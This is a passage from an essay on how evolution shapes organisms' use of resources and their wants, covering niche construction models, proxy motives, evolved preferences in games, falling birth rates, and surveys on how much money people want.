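| 10% (equal shares) | −1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.56 |

With equal shares, the builder receives 1 and loses 1 overall. If it keeps half, it receives 5 and comes out 3 ahead.

A builder that keeps 25% gains, but its neighbours gain more. If those neighbours are its only rivals, its type becomes rarer. Its type can still spread if it also competes with many groups that have no builder, because it does better than most of the population. It has to keep more than 28% to do better than its neighbours.

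With equal sharing, each of the ten would gain 8 if all of them built. If one stopped building, it would gain 9 and the others would gain only 7 each. As with the sippers and gulpers, an individual can do better by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. Chisholm, Connelly and colleagues (2018) point out in *The role of pleiotropy in the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction* that free riders can degrade the constructed environment until the builders die out.

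Builders can escape the trap by keeping others away from what they make. *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction*, an article from Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, mentions social spiders, which keep their webs for themselves and their offspring. A burrow also mostly shelters the animal that dug it. Chisholm and colleagues study another way out, in which the gene for building has a separate effect that benefits only its carrier. In the example with equal shares, a lone builder would gain overall if this private benefit were worth more than 1, but the benefit would have to exceed 2 for the builder to do better than its neighbours.

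Some construction becomes useless because it succeeds. Eastern grey squirrels that have lost nuts to thieves often dig extra, empty holes when they bury another one. *Constructed Games* models this with squirrels that each start with a nut worth 2. The effort of stealing subtracts 1 from a thief's payoff, and digging decoys subtracts 0.1 from the digger's. Without decoys, a thief paired with an honest squirrel ends up with 3 and its partner with nothing, so thieves take over. Decoys make theft fail, so a thief paired with an honest digger ends up with 1 while the digger has 1.9, and honest diggers spread.

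Once the thieves are gone, however, decoys are a waste. Honest squirrels that don't dig them get 2 and replace the diggers, which lets the thieves return, and the cycle repeats. The model treats decoys as perfectly effective at first, whereas real squirrels seem to learn the trick, so it illustrates the logic better than it describes real squirrels. But it shows how giving up the same 0.1 to dig decoys can be worthwhile in one generation and wasteful in a later one.

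### Selection in constructed environments

If organisms build structures to protect themselves from changes in their environment, selection on the traits those structures protect should be weaker and steadier. A chick in a well-insulated nest, for example, depends less on its own ability to keep warm. In *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) tested this by combining published studies of wild populations. They compared selection gradients, which measure how steeply fitness rises or falls with a trait, such as leg length, when other measured traits stay the same.

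Their data included 1,045 gradients from populations measured in more than one year and 257 from species measured in more than one place. A pooled set contained 1,230. Two researchers who did not know the measured values sorted the gradients by whether selection came mainly from something organisms had built or chosen, something they had not, or a mixture. They agreed on almost all of them.

Selection from constructed sources varied less from year to year than selection from other sources, and was weaker on average. The year-to-year result held when Clark and colleagues counted only physical structures such as nests, and it usually held when they deliberately misclassified a tenth of the data. The evidence for less variation between places was weaker, and the pattern reversed when they included only studies that had measured selection from both kinds of source.

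The main limitation is that only 48 of the 1,045 gradients came from purely constructed sources, and those 48 came from three studies. Another 534 came from unconstructed sources and 463 from mixed ones. The sorting also relied mostly on what the original researchers believed was causing selection. Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional.

Niche construction probably doesn't remove selection altogether. Humans control their environment more than any other species, yet human genes show signs of strong recent selection. Clothing and houses may have relaxed selection on traits that help people withstand cold, while farming and crowded settlements strengthened selection on other traits.

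If construction has a large effect on selection, it might also change how quickly bodies evolve. Wolff, Wierucka and colleagues (2021), in *Building behavior does not drive rates of phenotypic evolution in spiders*, looked for such an effect. Spiders suit the purpose because some live in webs or silk-lined burrows while others hunt in the open, and lineages have gained and lost the habit many times. The researchers estimated how fast bodies had evolved along each branch of the spider family tree and asked whether builders differed from non-builders:

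- **Body size, 815 species.** The data multiplied the odds that building makes no difference by 7.6.
- **Body size and shape, 749 species.** The data multiplied those odds by 2.5.
- **Six traits, including leg length and eye size, 340 species.** The data slightly favoured a difference, and multiplied the odds that builders evolve more slowly by 4.5.

Even in the third set, building explained less than 15% of the variation in rates, and most of that came from a single group of non-builders. The fastest-evolving spiders included those that mimic ants, hunt dangerous prey, or have moved into very different habitats.

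The spider result limits how far anyone can generalise from Clark and colleagues' finding, but the two are compatible. A burrow could steady selection on heat tolerance without affecting leg length. Building could also change the direction in which bodies evolve but not the speed, and a comparison of rates would miss that change.

### A separate process or a cause of selection?

Everyone in the debate accepts that beavers build dams and that dams affect beavers. They disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, comparable to natural selection. The 2014 article on the niche construction perspective is unusual because Kevin Laland, a leading advocate, wrote it with four sceptics.

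The sceptics define evolution as change in gene frequencies, and they recognise four processes that directly cause it: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. On this view, dairying changed the environment, as a new climate might have done, and natural selection then changed the gene frequencies, so dairying was a cause of selection rather than a fifth process.

Laland replies that a climate doesn't change to suit the creatures that live in it, whereas organisms alter their surroundings systematically, usually to their own short-term benefit, and the effects can build up over generations. He thinks anything that consistently steers selection this way should count as an evolutionary process. He also argues that the standard approach led biologists to neglect such feedback, and cites their mistake about whether dairying or adult milk digestion came first.

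The sceptics answer that a mistaken hypothesis doesn't count against the theory, which explains the corrected order just as well. They also doubt that niche construction systematically improves the fit between organisms and their surroundings. For example, parasites that compete to extract resources may kill their host sooner. The definition of niche construction is so broad that it includes the changes a rotting corpse makes to the soil.

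*On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* quotes a harsher review by Edmund Brodie, who called it a "straw man" to suggest that biologists see selection as something living things cannot influence. He traced the basic idea back at least to Fisher, who seems to have assumed that growing populations degrade their environments.

Much of this is a disagreement about the word "process". Laland and the sceptics agree that standard theory can, in principle, account for any case of niche construction. The sceptics have the stronger argument about definitions, because selection still sorts the variants. Laland has a fair point about research habits, since a biologist who treats the environment as fixed will miss the delays in the two-gene models. The claim that matters for resources is that selection on a lineage that alters its environment depends partly on what that lineage did in the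 past, and according to *Through Time and Across Traits*, both sides accept this.

### Efficiency in a changing environment

Step 1 of the argument is that selection favours efficient designs, but how efficient a design is depends on the environment, which organisms can change. Lactase, the enzyme that digests lactose, is useless to an adult who never drinks milk, and making it takes a little energy. Lactose supplies about 30% of the energy in whole cow's milk, so the same enzyme can noticeably increase the energy a herder gets from each cup.

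Some pines create conditions that favour apparently wasteful traits. They accumulate oils or litter that help forest fires spread. The fires waste an enormous amount of wood, but these species have evolved resistance to fire, and the seeds of some won't germinate without it.

Organisms that reshape their environment sometimes use fewer resources as a result, but not always. If a nest takes 20 units of energy to build and saves a bird 1 unit a day for 30 days, the bird saves 10 units overall. If the nest lasts only 15 days, the bird uses 5 units more than it saves, but selection can still favour building if more chicks survive.

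Dairying increased the resources people used. A cow eats several times as much energy as she gives back in milk, but herders still benefited because she eats grass, which people can't digest. Cattle let them get food from large areas of pasture that had fed them little before.

Organisms can also come to depend on the structures around them. Heath monitors, a kind of Australian lizard, lay their eggs in termite mounds, which the termites keep warm. Laland explains in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* that parts of the lizards' range are too cold for their eggs to survive anywhere else. A species that relies on its own structures, however, has to maintain them itself. Beavers, for example, keep cutting wood to repair their dams long after the lake has filled.

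## How selection shapes what creatures want

A beaver can repair its dam without knowing that dams help beavers leave descendants. It only needs an urge to pile up sticks and mud where water is escaping. Such an urge is a proxy motive, a want that selection favoured because satisfying it usually raised fitness. Hunger, lust and the wish for esteem are human examples.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. A fitness-maximiser would work out which action leaves the most descendants and take it. An adaptation-executor acts on the urges that served its ancestors, whether or not they still serve it. The two behave alike as long as conditions resemble those of the past. Suppose a liking for sugar once led people to ripe fruit. Where sweets are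 plentiful, a fitness-maximiser would stop eating them once they began to harm its prospects of leaving descendants, while an adaptation-executor might continue even after learning of the harm. Falling birth rates in rich countries suggest that people are adaptation-executors.

Selection has a single criterion, fitness, but it has left humans with many separate wants. People seek tasty food, sex, status, music and knowledge, often each for its own sake. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky traces this to the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No animal could work out that eating sugar in autumn would build the fat it needed to survive the winter and reproduce the next year, but it could enjoy the taste of an apple. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get the things they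 already found rewarding. Replacing these motives with a desire for fitness would have required many changes at once, as well as a concept of fitness, which nobody had until biologists worked it out.

### Why wanting descendants is not enough

Yudkowsky describes proxy motives as left over from simpler minds. They may also be the best design for a mind that can reason. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, compares selection to a designer whose agent must cope with a complicated world. A list of instructions fails because the agent meets too many different situations. Giving the agent the goal of reproducing and letting it calculate how to do so probably fails too, because a nervous system has too little computing power to predict how every possible action will affect reproduction.

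Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that other wants can help even an agent that calculates well, if it misreads its evidence. In their model, an animal can eat some food or leave it. Success means living long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is p if the animal eats and q if it doesn't. The animal estimates both, and δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. It values success at 1 and the pleasure of eating at y, so it eats whenever:

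δ + y > 0

If y is zero, the animal cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best only if p and q really are equal, on average, in the cases where the animal thinks they are equal. Otherwise, the best y satisfies:

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

In words, the pleasure should be just large enough that the animal is undecided when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good.

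In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. q is always one third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1, so it often underrates the danger of going hungry. An animal that cares only about success then succeeds 50% of the time. One that also enjoys eating does best when y is one third, and it then succeeds 52.5% of the time. It sometimes eats food it should have refused, but it more than makes up for this by refusing less of the food it should have eaten. An animal that knew both chances exactly would succeed 55.6% of the time, and enjoying eating would only lower that rate.

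A slight distaste for the food can improve the animal's decisions even when its errors aren't one-sided, as in another example where its estimates of p and q are both correct on average. Only the close calls matter, because a small change in y can't alter any other decision.

The model also suggests that urges should be strongest where judgement is least informative. People can't stop themselves blinking for more than a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people are unlikely to have reliable information that going longer without blinking would be a good idea.

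A separate desire for something that leads to a goal is useful only if the animal misjudges how well it leads there. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. Likewise, people who want food and safety, and who know that land provides both, don't need a separate desire for land. This counts against the idea that selection would produce a desire for resources for their own sake. But such a desire could help people who underestimate their future needs. Samuelson and Swinkels note that famine may follow many generations of plenty, a pattern nobody can learn from one lifetime's experience. An urge to eat or store more than seems necessary would then be useful.

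The theory may also explain temptation. A hunter can judge fairly well whether today's hunt is too dangerous, but he is bad at judging whether he can safely skip a meal. So it helps if seeing an uneaten steak makes him miserable, because he will then eat nearly every steak in front of him without taking foolish risks to get one. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why cashews are much harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. So how much of a resource people want may depend on how much of it they can see.

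The economist Arthur Robson makes a related argument. Creatures have to learn which foods are good in their particular surroundings, and the number of their descendants is too small a sample to learn from. A woman with four surviving children can't tell from that number which of a hundred foods helped, but she gets feedback from hunger and taste after every meal.

All this assumes that the animal interprets its evidence by the same rule in every situation. If selection could give the animal a separate, correct rule for each situation, the animal would do best to want only descendants. Selection seems unable to do this for humans. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and Samuelson and Swinkels suspect that it would still guide people less well than their sense of taste does.

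Their result gives some support to Hanson's prediction that our descendants will value reproduction directly, since creatures that understand the world better have less need for proxy motives. But some errors in understanding would probably remain, and the change would require many generations in which people who wanted descendants directly left more descendants than others did. Yudkowsky suggests that a billion more years of selection might be enough.

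### Why satisfaction fades

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, offer a reason why a creature with proxy motives might not stay content even if it reached a point where it had enough. They treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options. It has a highest and a lowest reading, because a brain can produce only so much pleasure or pain, and it can't register very small differences.

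Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100 and a forager can't notice differences of less than one point. If the scale covers harvests from 0 to 1,000 fruits, she is equally happy with 50 fruits and 55, which are half a point apart. If it covers only 40 to 60 fruits, the same difference is 25 points. But in a season when every plan brings in at least 400 fruits, that narrow scale would score them all at 100, and she would have no reason to choose the best one. The scale is most useful if it moves with the harvest she can expect, as the pupil of an eye adjusts to the light.

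In the simplest version of the theory, the best scale has a single step. The forager is happy if her harvest reaches a benchmark and unhappy if it doesn't. The benchmark is the harvest that she could expect if she made the best possible choices, so it depends on whatever helps to predict that harvest. If good fortune tends to last, last year's harvest is a good guide. If the weather affects everyone, her neighbours' harvests help to separate her own performance from luck. When both are true, Rayo and Becker derive this rule:

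benchmark = her harvest last year + the change in her neighbours' average harvest

Suppose everyone gathered 50 baskets of fruit last year. This year one woman gathers 60 and her neighbours average 65. Her benchmark is her own harvest last year plus her neighbours' average gain, or 50 + 15 = 65, so she is unhappy although she has a fifth more fruit than before. If all the harvests stay the same next year, her benchmark falls to 60 and she meets it, even though she is still 5 baskets behind her neighbours' average.

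After ten years of rising harvests, the forager is on average no happier than she was at the start. She still makes a full effort, because that gives her the best chance of reaching the next benchmark. Fading satisfaction can therefore keep a creature striving indefinitely.

She might notice the pattern and hold back this year to make next year's benchmark easier. When only last year's harvest sets the benchmark, this isn't worthwhile if she cares even slightly less about next year's happiness than about this year's. People also tend to underestimate how much they will adapt, so they choose as if outcomes will please them more than they do. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this may be useful too, because someone who foresaw how their satisfaction would adjust might make worse choices between the present and the future.

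These theories explain why selection might favour fading satisfaction, but they aren't direct evidence that it did. Burnham and Phelan (2023) go further in *Biological welfare economics*, claiming that selection shaped all human emotions solely to raise people's relative reproductive success. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that drift and stalling leave many imperfections in place. Rayo and Becker's explanation requires only that an adjustable scale helped hunter-gatherers enough for selection to favour it.

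### When it pays to want something else

In the models so far, an animal's motives affect only its own choices. They can also change how its rivals behave. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and more profitable firms grow or attract imitators, so that profit plays the part of fitness. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂ units, the price is:

price = 12 − q₁ − q₂

A firm that wants only profit does best to subtract its rival's output from 12 and produce half of what remains. Two such firms each produce 4 units, sell them at a price of 4 and earn 16.

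Now suppose the first owner loves selling, and values each unit sold at 3 on top of the profit. She sells more, her rival cuts back, and she earns more profit than if she had wanted only profit. The table shows how the results change as her love of selling varies.

| Extra value per unit (first firm, second firm) | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
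| 6, 0 | 8, 2 | 2 | 16, 4 |
| 2.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Against a rival that wants only profit, a taste of 3 is the most profitable. A taste of 6 gives no advantage, because the extra output lowers the price too much. If both firms can evolve such a taste, the best strength for each is one quarter of the difference between 12 and the rival's taste, so they settle at 2.4. Both then earn less than two firms that want only profit would, just as trees in a forest have less growth left over when they all grow tall.

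Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that some departure from maximising payoffs is nearly always an advantage in a broad class of games. They compare two effects of a slight taste for something other than the payoff:

- **The direct effect** comes from the change in the player's own action. It is negligible at first, because the player starts from the action with the highest payoff, and small steps away from the top of a hill lose very little height.
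- **The indirect effect** comes from the rival's response. Nothing makes this effect vanish, except by coincidence.

Suppose the first owner values each unit she sells at 0.3 more than the profit it brings. Her rival cuts back from 4 units to 3.9, so she produces 4.2 and her profit rises by 0.38. If the rival had kept producing 4, she would have produced 4.15 and her profit would have fallen by about 0.02.

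The theorem shows that for almost every game in the class and almost every kind of distortion, some degree of distortion, positive or negative, raises a player's actual payoff when the opponent has none. A process that favours higher payoffs therefore cannot end with a population made up entirely of payoff-maximisers. The exceptions, such as two firms that sell in separate markets and never affect each other, are special cases that tiny changes to the game would usually remove.

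Heifetz and colleagues prove this for games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as any quantity of output, and settle on a choice inside that range. The proof doesn't cover the sippers and gulpers, who have only two options. A very slight taste for sipping wouldn't change their choice, because gulping always brings one more offspring.

The theorem also doesn't reveal which distortion to expect. A taste for small output would have lowered the first firm's profit, and in other games selection could favour either altruism or spite. *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, a companion article by Heifetz and colleagues, works out the direction in particular cases. In a more general version of the firms example, a is the starting price (12 above) and b measures how much one player's output lowers the other's price. The taste settles at:

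b²a / (4 + 2b − b²)

The two firms are the case b = 1. The article covers only values strictly between −1 and 1, but the same calculation works for b = 1. If b is negative, each player's effort helps the other. With b = −0.5 and a = 12, the taste settles at about 1.1, and each player earns 66.6 instead of the 64 that two pure payoff-maximisers would get. So the same kind of taste can make everyone better off or worse off. The article describes this taste as optimism, because a player who overestimates the return on its own effort behaves the same way as one who enjoys the effort.

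### When others cannot see the motive

The owner who loves selling gains from that taste only because her rival knows how much she will produce. Suppose instead that owners meet once, at random, and cannot see each other's tastes. If nearly all of them are profit-maximisers, each expects her rival to produce 4 units. An owner with a taste of 3 then produces 5.5 units, her rival still produces 4, and the price falls to 2.5. She earns 13.75 instead of the 16 she would earn as a profit-maximiser, so selection works against her taste. A population in which every owner has a taste of 2.4 is unstable, because a rare profit-maximiser would produce 3.6 units and earn 12.96, while the others earn 11.52.

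*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion in a general model. When nobody can observe others' preferences, wanting only one's own payoff is locally stable in nearly all standard settings and globally stable in many. The result applies when society divides into many groups, each too small to have much effect on the whole.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed any preferences in games with a limited number of options. They found that when players can't see each other's preferences, stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium, where no player could get a higher actual payoff by changing only their own behaviour. This restricts what players do more than what they want. For example, an owner who likes the number four and always makes four units earns as much as a profit-maximiser, as long as the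 other firms make four too.

Dekel and colleagues found that when players can see each other's preferences, stable behaviour must instead give them the highest payoff they could get by all acting alike. For example, gulpers get 2 offspring from each meeting. Suppose a few animals prefer to sip with partners who share their preference and to gulp with everyone else. If they can recognise each other, they each get 3 offspring when they meet and still get 2 from meeting anyone else, so they spread.

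Even occasional recognition can be enough, because if these animals recognise each other in only one meeting in a hundred, they gain in that meeting and lose nothing in the rest. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that strict equilibria such as gulping remain stable if the signals are almost uninformative, however often animals receive them. An animal that keeps mistaking gulpers for friends will sip with them and get only 1.

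The selling owner's rival therefore doesn't need to see her taste perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues show in a similar example that the taste survives if rivals see it with limited error, or see it clearly in only some of their meetings. Repeated contact can also be enough. If the owner starts by making 5.5 units and her rival adjusts to what she did last time, he cuts back to 3.25. She then makes 5.875, he makes about 3.06, and they soon reach the 6 and 3 in the table.

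Bluffing is a harder problem for the theorem. If an owner convinced her rival that she would make 6 units, her most profitable choice would be to make 4.5. She would earn 20.25, more than if she really loved selling. Bluffers would spread until rivals stopped believing them. Visible motives can therefore keep their advantage only if they are hard to fake, like ornaments that only healthy males can grow. The economist Robert Frank has argued that emotions can commit people to a course of action, and a flash of anger may be hard enough to fake that others take it seriously.

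Selection can also favour motives other than self-interest when nobody can see them. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) keep preferences private but let people meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. The stable motive is then a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality, the wish to do whatever would bring the best payoff if everyone did the same. In the firms example, this motive lowers output, unlike the love of selling. Two fully selfish owners each make 4 units, two fully moral owners each make 3 and earn 18, and two owners with an even mixture of the motives each make about 3.4 and earn 17.6.

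### From motives to demand for resources

Step 3 of the argument is that evolved agents come to want resources without limit. The theories in this section give no reason to expect evolved creatures to want only fitness and resources. But a creature can demand a lot of resources without wanting them for their own sake. If each unit in the firms example takes a tonne of steel, two owners who love selling use 9.6 tonnes because of that taste, 20% more than the 8 tonnes two profit-maximisers use, though neither pair cares about steel.

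Fading satisfaction could have a much larger effect. Suppose people are content only if they have 2% more than the year before. After a century they would need about seven times as much as at the start, and after a thousand years about 400 million times as much, even though no one had to want more than a 2% increase in any year.

However, Rayo and Becker's theory does not imply such growth by itself, because the benchmark follows what people can achieve. If an orchard produces 60 baskets in an average year and good years don't make the next one better, the forager's benchmark stays at 60. She reaches it about half the time, and she keeps trying without needing a second orchard. Her benchmark keeps rising only if something such as better tools or new land keeps raising the harvest.

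## What people want when resources are plentiful

Humans are the only highly intelligent species known to have evolved, and over the past two centuries many have become far richer than any forager. They therefore offer a test of step 3 of the argument, that evolved agents come to want resources without limit. If people want resources as a means to more descendants, they should have larger families as they get richer. If they want resources for their own sake, they should keep wanting more however much they have.

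### Falling birth rates

In many small-scale societies, richer people have more children. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes many anthropological studies that found this, especially for men. In populations that depend more on markets, researchers often find that wealthier people have fewer children, or that wealth and family size aren't linked.

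Birth rates have also fallen worldwide as incomes have risen. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* puts the global average at almost five births per woman in 1950 and 2.2 now. Women average 1.5 to 1.6 births in the United States, Britain and France and 0.8 in South Korea, but 5.9 in Somalia and Chad.

A rich country needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its population steady without migration. In AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde puts the figure for the whole world closer to 2.2, because poorer countries have more sex-selective abortion and more deaths among young women. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), he and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement. The United Nations'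 *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates 2.25 births per woman, which would put humanity slightly above it. But of the 236 countries that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied, 219 have their own downward trends in fertility, and none of these is levelling off.

Wealth cannot fully explain falling birth rates, because recent falls have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Colombia, Iran and Turkey now have lower birth rates than the United States. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) reports that countries began their declines at very different income levels, and were more likely to begin once geographically or culturally close countries had done so. People seem to learn from their neighbours that small families are normal.

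Some people also have fewer children than they want. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* describes a United Nations survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which nearly one in five expected to have no children or fewer than they would like. But most people's ideal was two or three children, and many parents in rich countries could feed several more.

Small families can still use many resources. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that children in modern economies no longer help produce what the family needs, and take longer to learn the skills employers want. Parents with two children may spend as much on schooling them as their great-grandparents spent on feeding six.

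### Four generations in Sweden

Spending more on fewer children could still be a good way to leave descendants, if the advantages passed down the family and led later generations to have more children. Some evolutionary researchers have proposed that this is why people choose small families. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, using official registers to trace their descendants up to the end of 2009.

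The table shows how much better people did if they came from a small family or a household of high social position. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people vary. For example, if marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 0.33 is about 5 points.

| | School marks | Entering university | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents had 1–2 children, compared with 7 or more | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
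| Household head in a higher non-manual job, compared with unskilled manual work | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

These advantages extended to the parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren but weakened with each generation. Family size explained 2% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren. Households that already had a high social position benefited most from having small families.

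These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Later generations from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person in the Uppsala group. They multiplied the number of children each living descendant could still expect by that descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. Long-term fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had, and showed no sign of falling even in the largest families. People in the group had 1.7 children on average, and those children had 1.8 each. At that rate, a parent of four would have about seven grandchildren and a parent of two would have fewer than four.

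The result fits the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce. Now that nearly all children survive, people who limit their families to get ahead give up descendants for little reproductive benefit. The desires for wealth and status would then be proxy motives, like hunger.

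The study followed people born in one part of one country, and parents who had few children may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Goodman and colleagues suspect that small families bring larger social advantages in countries with less equal incomes and weaker welfare states. The study is strong evidence against the idea that people have fewer children in order to have more descendants later. It does not show that people want only modest amounts of wealth, because the small families ended up with higher incomes.

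### How much money is enough?

The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno surveyed about 8,000 people in 33 countries (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). Each person imagined an "absolutely ideal life" and chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery to pay for it. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world. The chance of winning was the same for every prize.

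Anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the $100 billion. Fewer than a quarter of people did overall, and the share ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, according to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less.

The top prize was more popular in countries where people emphasise group life more and accept inequality more readily. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose it, compared with fewer than 20% of people in Britain. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China was an exception, because few people there chose the top prize even though the country scores high on both measures. Younger people were more likely to choose it, but gender, education and social class made little difference.

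Nobody in the survey gave up real money by choosing a modest amount, and some people may have understated what they wanted so as not to seem greedy. They were also only imagining having the money, whereas someone who actually won $10 million might soon get used to it and want more, as theories of fading satisfaction predict. But choosing $100 billion does not prove that someone is greedy. People who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

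A limited want can also be very large. Giving a million dollars to each of the world's eight billion people would take about 70 times what the world economy produces in a year. The survey is evidence against unlimited wants, but people who would be satisfied with a million dollars could still compete for resources for a long time.

Some economists replied that Bain had overlooked earlier evidence from Richard Easterlin, who had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. The surveys asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people kept wanting about two more goods than they had, even as their incomes rose. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the data using all 11,865 participants, because Easterlin had used only selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled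 wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

A list of ten goods is a poor test of whether wants run out, because someone who has all ten might still want something that isn't on the list, such as a yacht. Bain replies in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that the same problem affects Easterlin's conclusion just as much. He adds that only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which suggests that how much people want depends partly on the society they live in.

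### Luxury as courtship

The people who chose $10 million were thinking about their own ideal lives, and might have answered differently if their neighbours had each won $100 million. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that rich people buy expensive things largely to show that they can, which he called conspicuous consumption. A silver spoon carries soup no better than a steel one, but it signals wealth because poor people cannot afford it.

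The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller connected Veblen's idea to sexual selection in *Waste is good*, a 1999 essay in Prospect. He compares a £9,652 pair of headphones with a £25 pair that sounded nearly as good to most people. An evolved liking for music might explain why people buy the cheap pair. Miller thinks that men mostly buy the expensive pair to impress potential partners, and that the high price appeals to them because poorer buyers can't afford it. In his view, luxury and much of human culture are courtship displays, like a peacock's train.

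Gianni De Fraja turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *The Origin of Utility* (2009). In the model, people use visible consumption to signal qualities that matter to a partner but are hard to see. Selection then favours a desire to consume more than survival requires. De Fraja shows that under these conditions, the economist's problem of maximising satisfaction has the same mathematical form as the biologist's problem of maximising fitness. The model explains how a desire for ever more consumption could have evolved, but it is not evidence that one did. In modern societies, maximising satisfaction also no longer seems to maximise fitness. Miller himself notes that rich people often have no more children than poor people, and suggests that the urge to display evolved when some men had many wives.

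Mendoza Straffon (2021), in *The Peacock Fallacy*, accepts that art can be a costly signal but doubts that it advertises good genes. She reviews several kinds of evidence that people choose partners for direct benefits, such as food, protection and social standing:

- **Hunting.** In some forager societies, good hunters have high status and often father more children, but those children are not especially likely to survive. Children of prestigious men with access to more resources do survive better.
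- **Artists.** A study that set out to show that creativity is attractive found that people were drawn to successful artists because of their status.
- **Arranged marriages.** Families tend to care less about looks than about whether a suitor works hard and comes from a good family.

She also discusses experiments in which men spent more conspicuously when they had a chance of a short-term relationship. Women found such men more attractive as short-term partners, which fits Miller's account, but the women may have been responding to the men's money.

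Mendoza Straffon concludes that art mainly helps people gain and display prestige, as Veblen thought. Prestige also matters outside courtship, so this account can explain why people compete for it long after they have found a partner. The courtship and prestige accounts both explain why people might want more than they need, but if art signals prestige, what people compete over should depend more on what their society admires.

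### Why not everyone can have high status

Even when a good harvest feeds a whole village, not everyone there can be richer than average. If ten people each want to be the richest, nine will be disappointed however much they all have.

Competition for rank can therefore create an unlimited demand for resources even when each competitor wants something limited. Suppose two suitors want to marry the same person, and the marriage is worth 100 to each of them. Each suitor's chance of success equals his share of the total display. If he buys x units of display, his rival buys y, and each unit costs c, his average gain is:

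100x / (x + y) − cx

When each does the best he can against the other, both buy 25/c units of display, where c is the cost of a unit. If a unit costs 1, each buys 25 units, succeeds half the time and gains 25 on average, compared with 50 if neither had bought any. If display becomes a hundred times cheaper, each buys 2,500 units and still succeeds half the time, whereas they would not eat a hundred times as much bread if its price fell as far.

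Miller gives engagement rings in Japan as a real example of such a contest. Japanese couples used not to bother with them. In the 1970s, the diamond company De Beers ran an advertising campaign in Japan, and grooms came under pressure to spend at least two months' salary on a ring. If every salary doubled, grooms who followed this rule would spend twice as much without looking any more committed.

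However, spending more money does not always use more resources. A peacock burns energy to grow his train, but Miller points out that most of the extra price of a luxury car goes to other people, who can spend it on something else. The waste is only the extra steel, leather, fuel and labour that went into the car. People can also compete through wit or kindness, which take little material. And they can value different kinds of success, so the best singer in a town and its best chess player may both feel they are at the top.

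Miller thinks competition for status helps explain why birth rates fell. As people spent more of their twenties on education, careers and shopping, they had less time for children. This explanation fits the Swedish evidence that small families got ahead, but it does not easily explain why birth rates have recently fallen most among poorer women.

### Are humans an evolutionary success?

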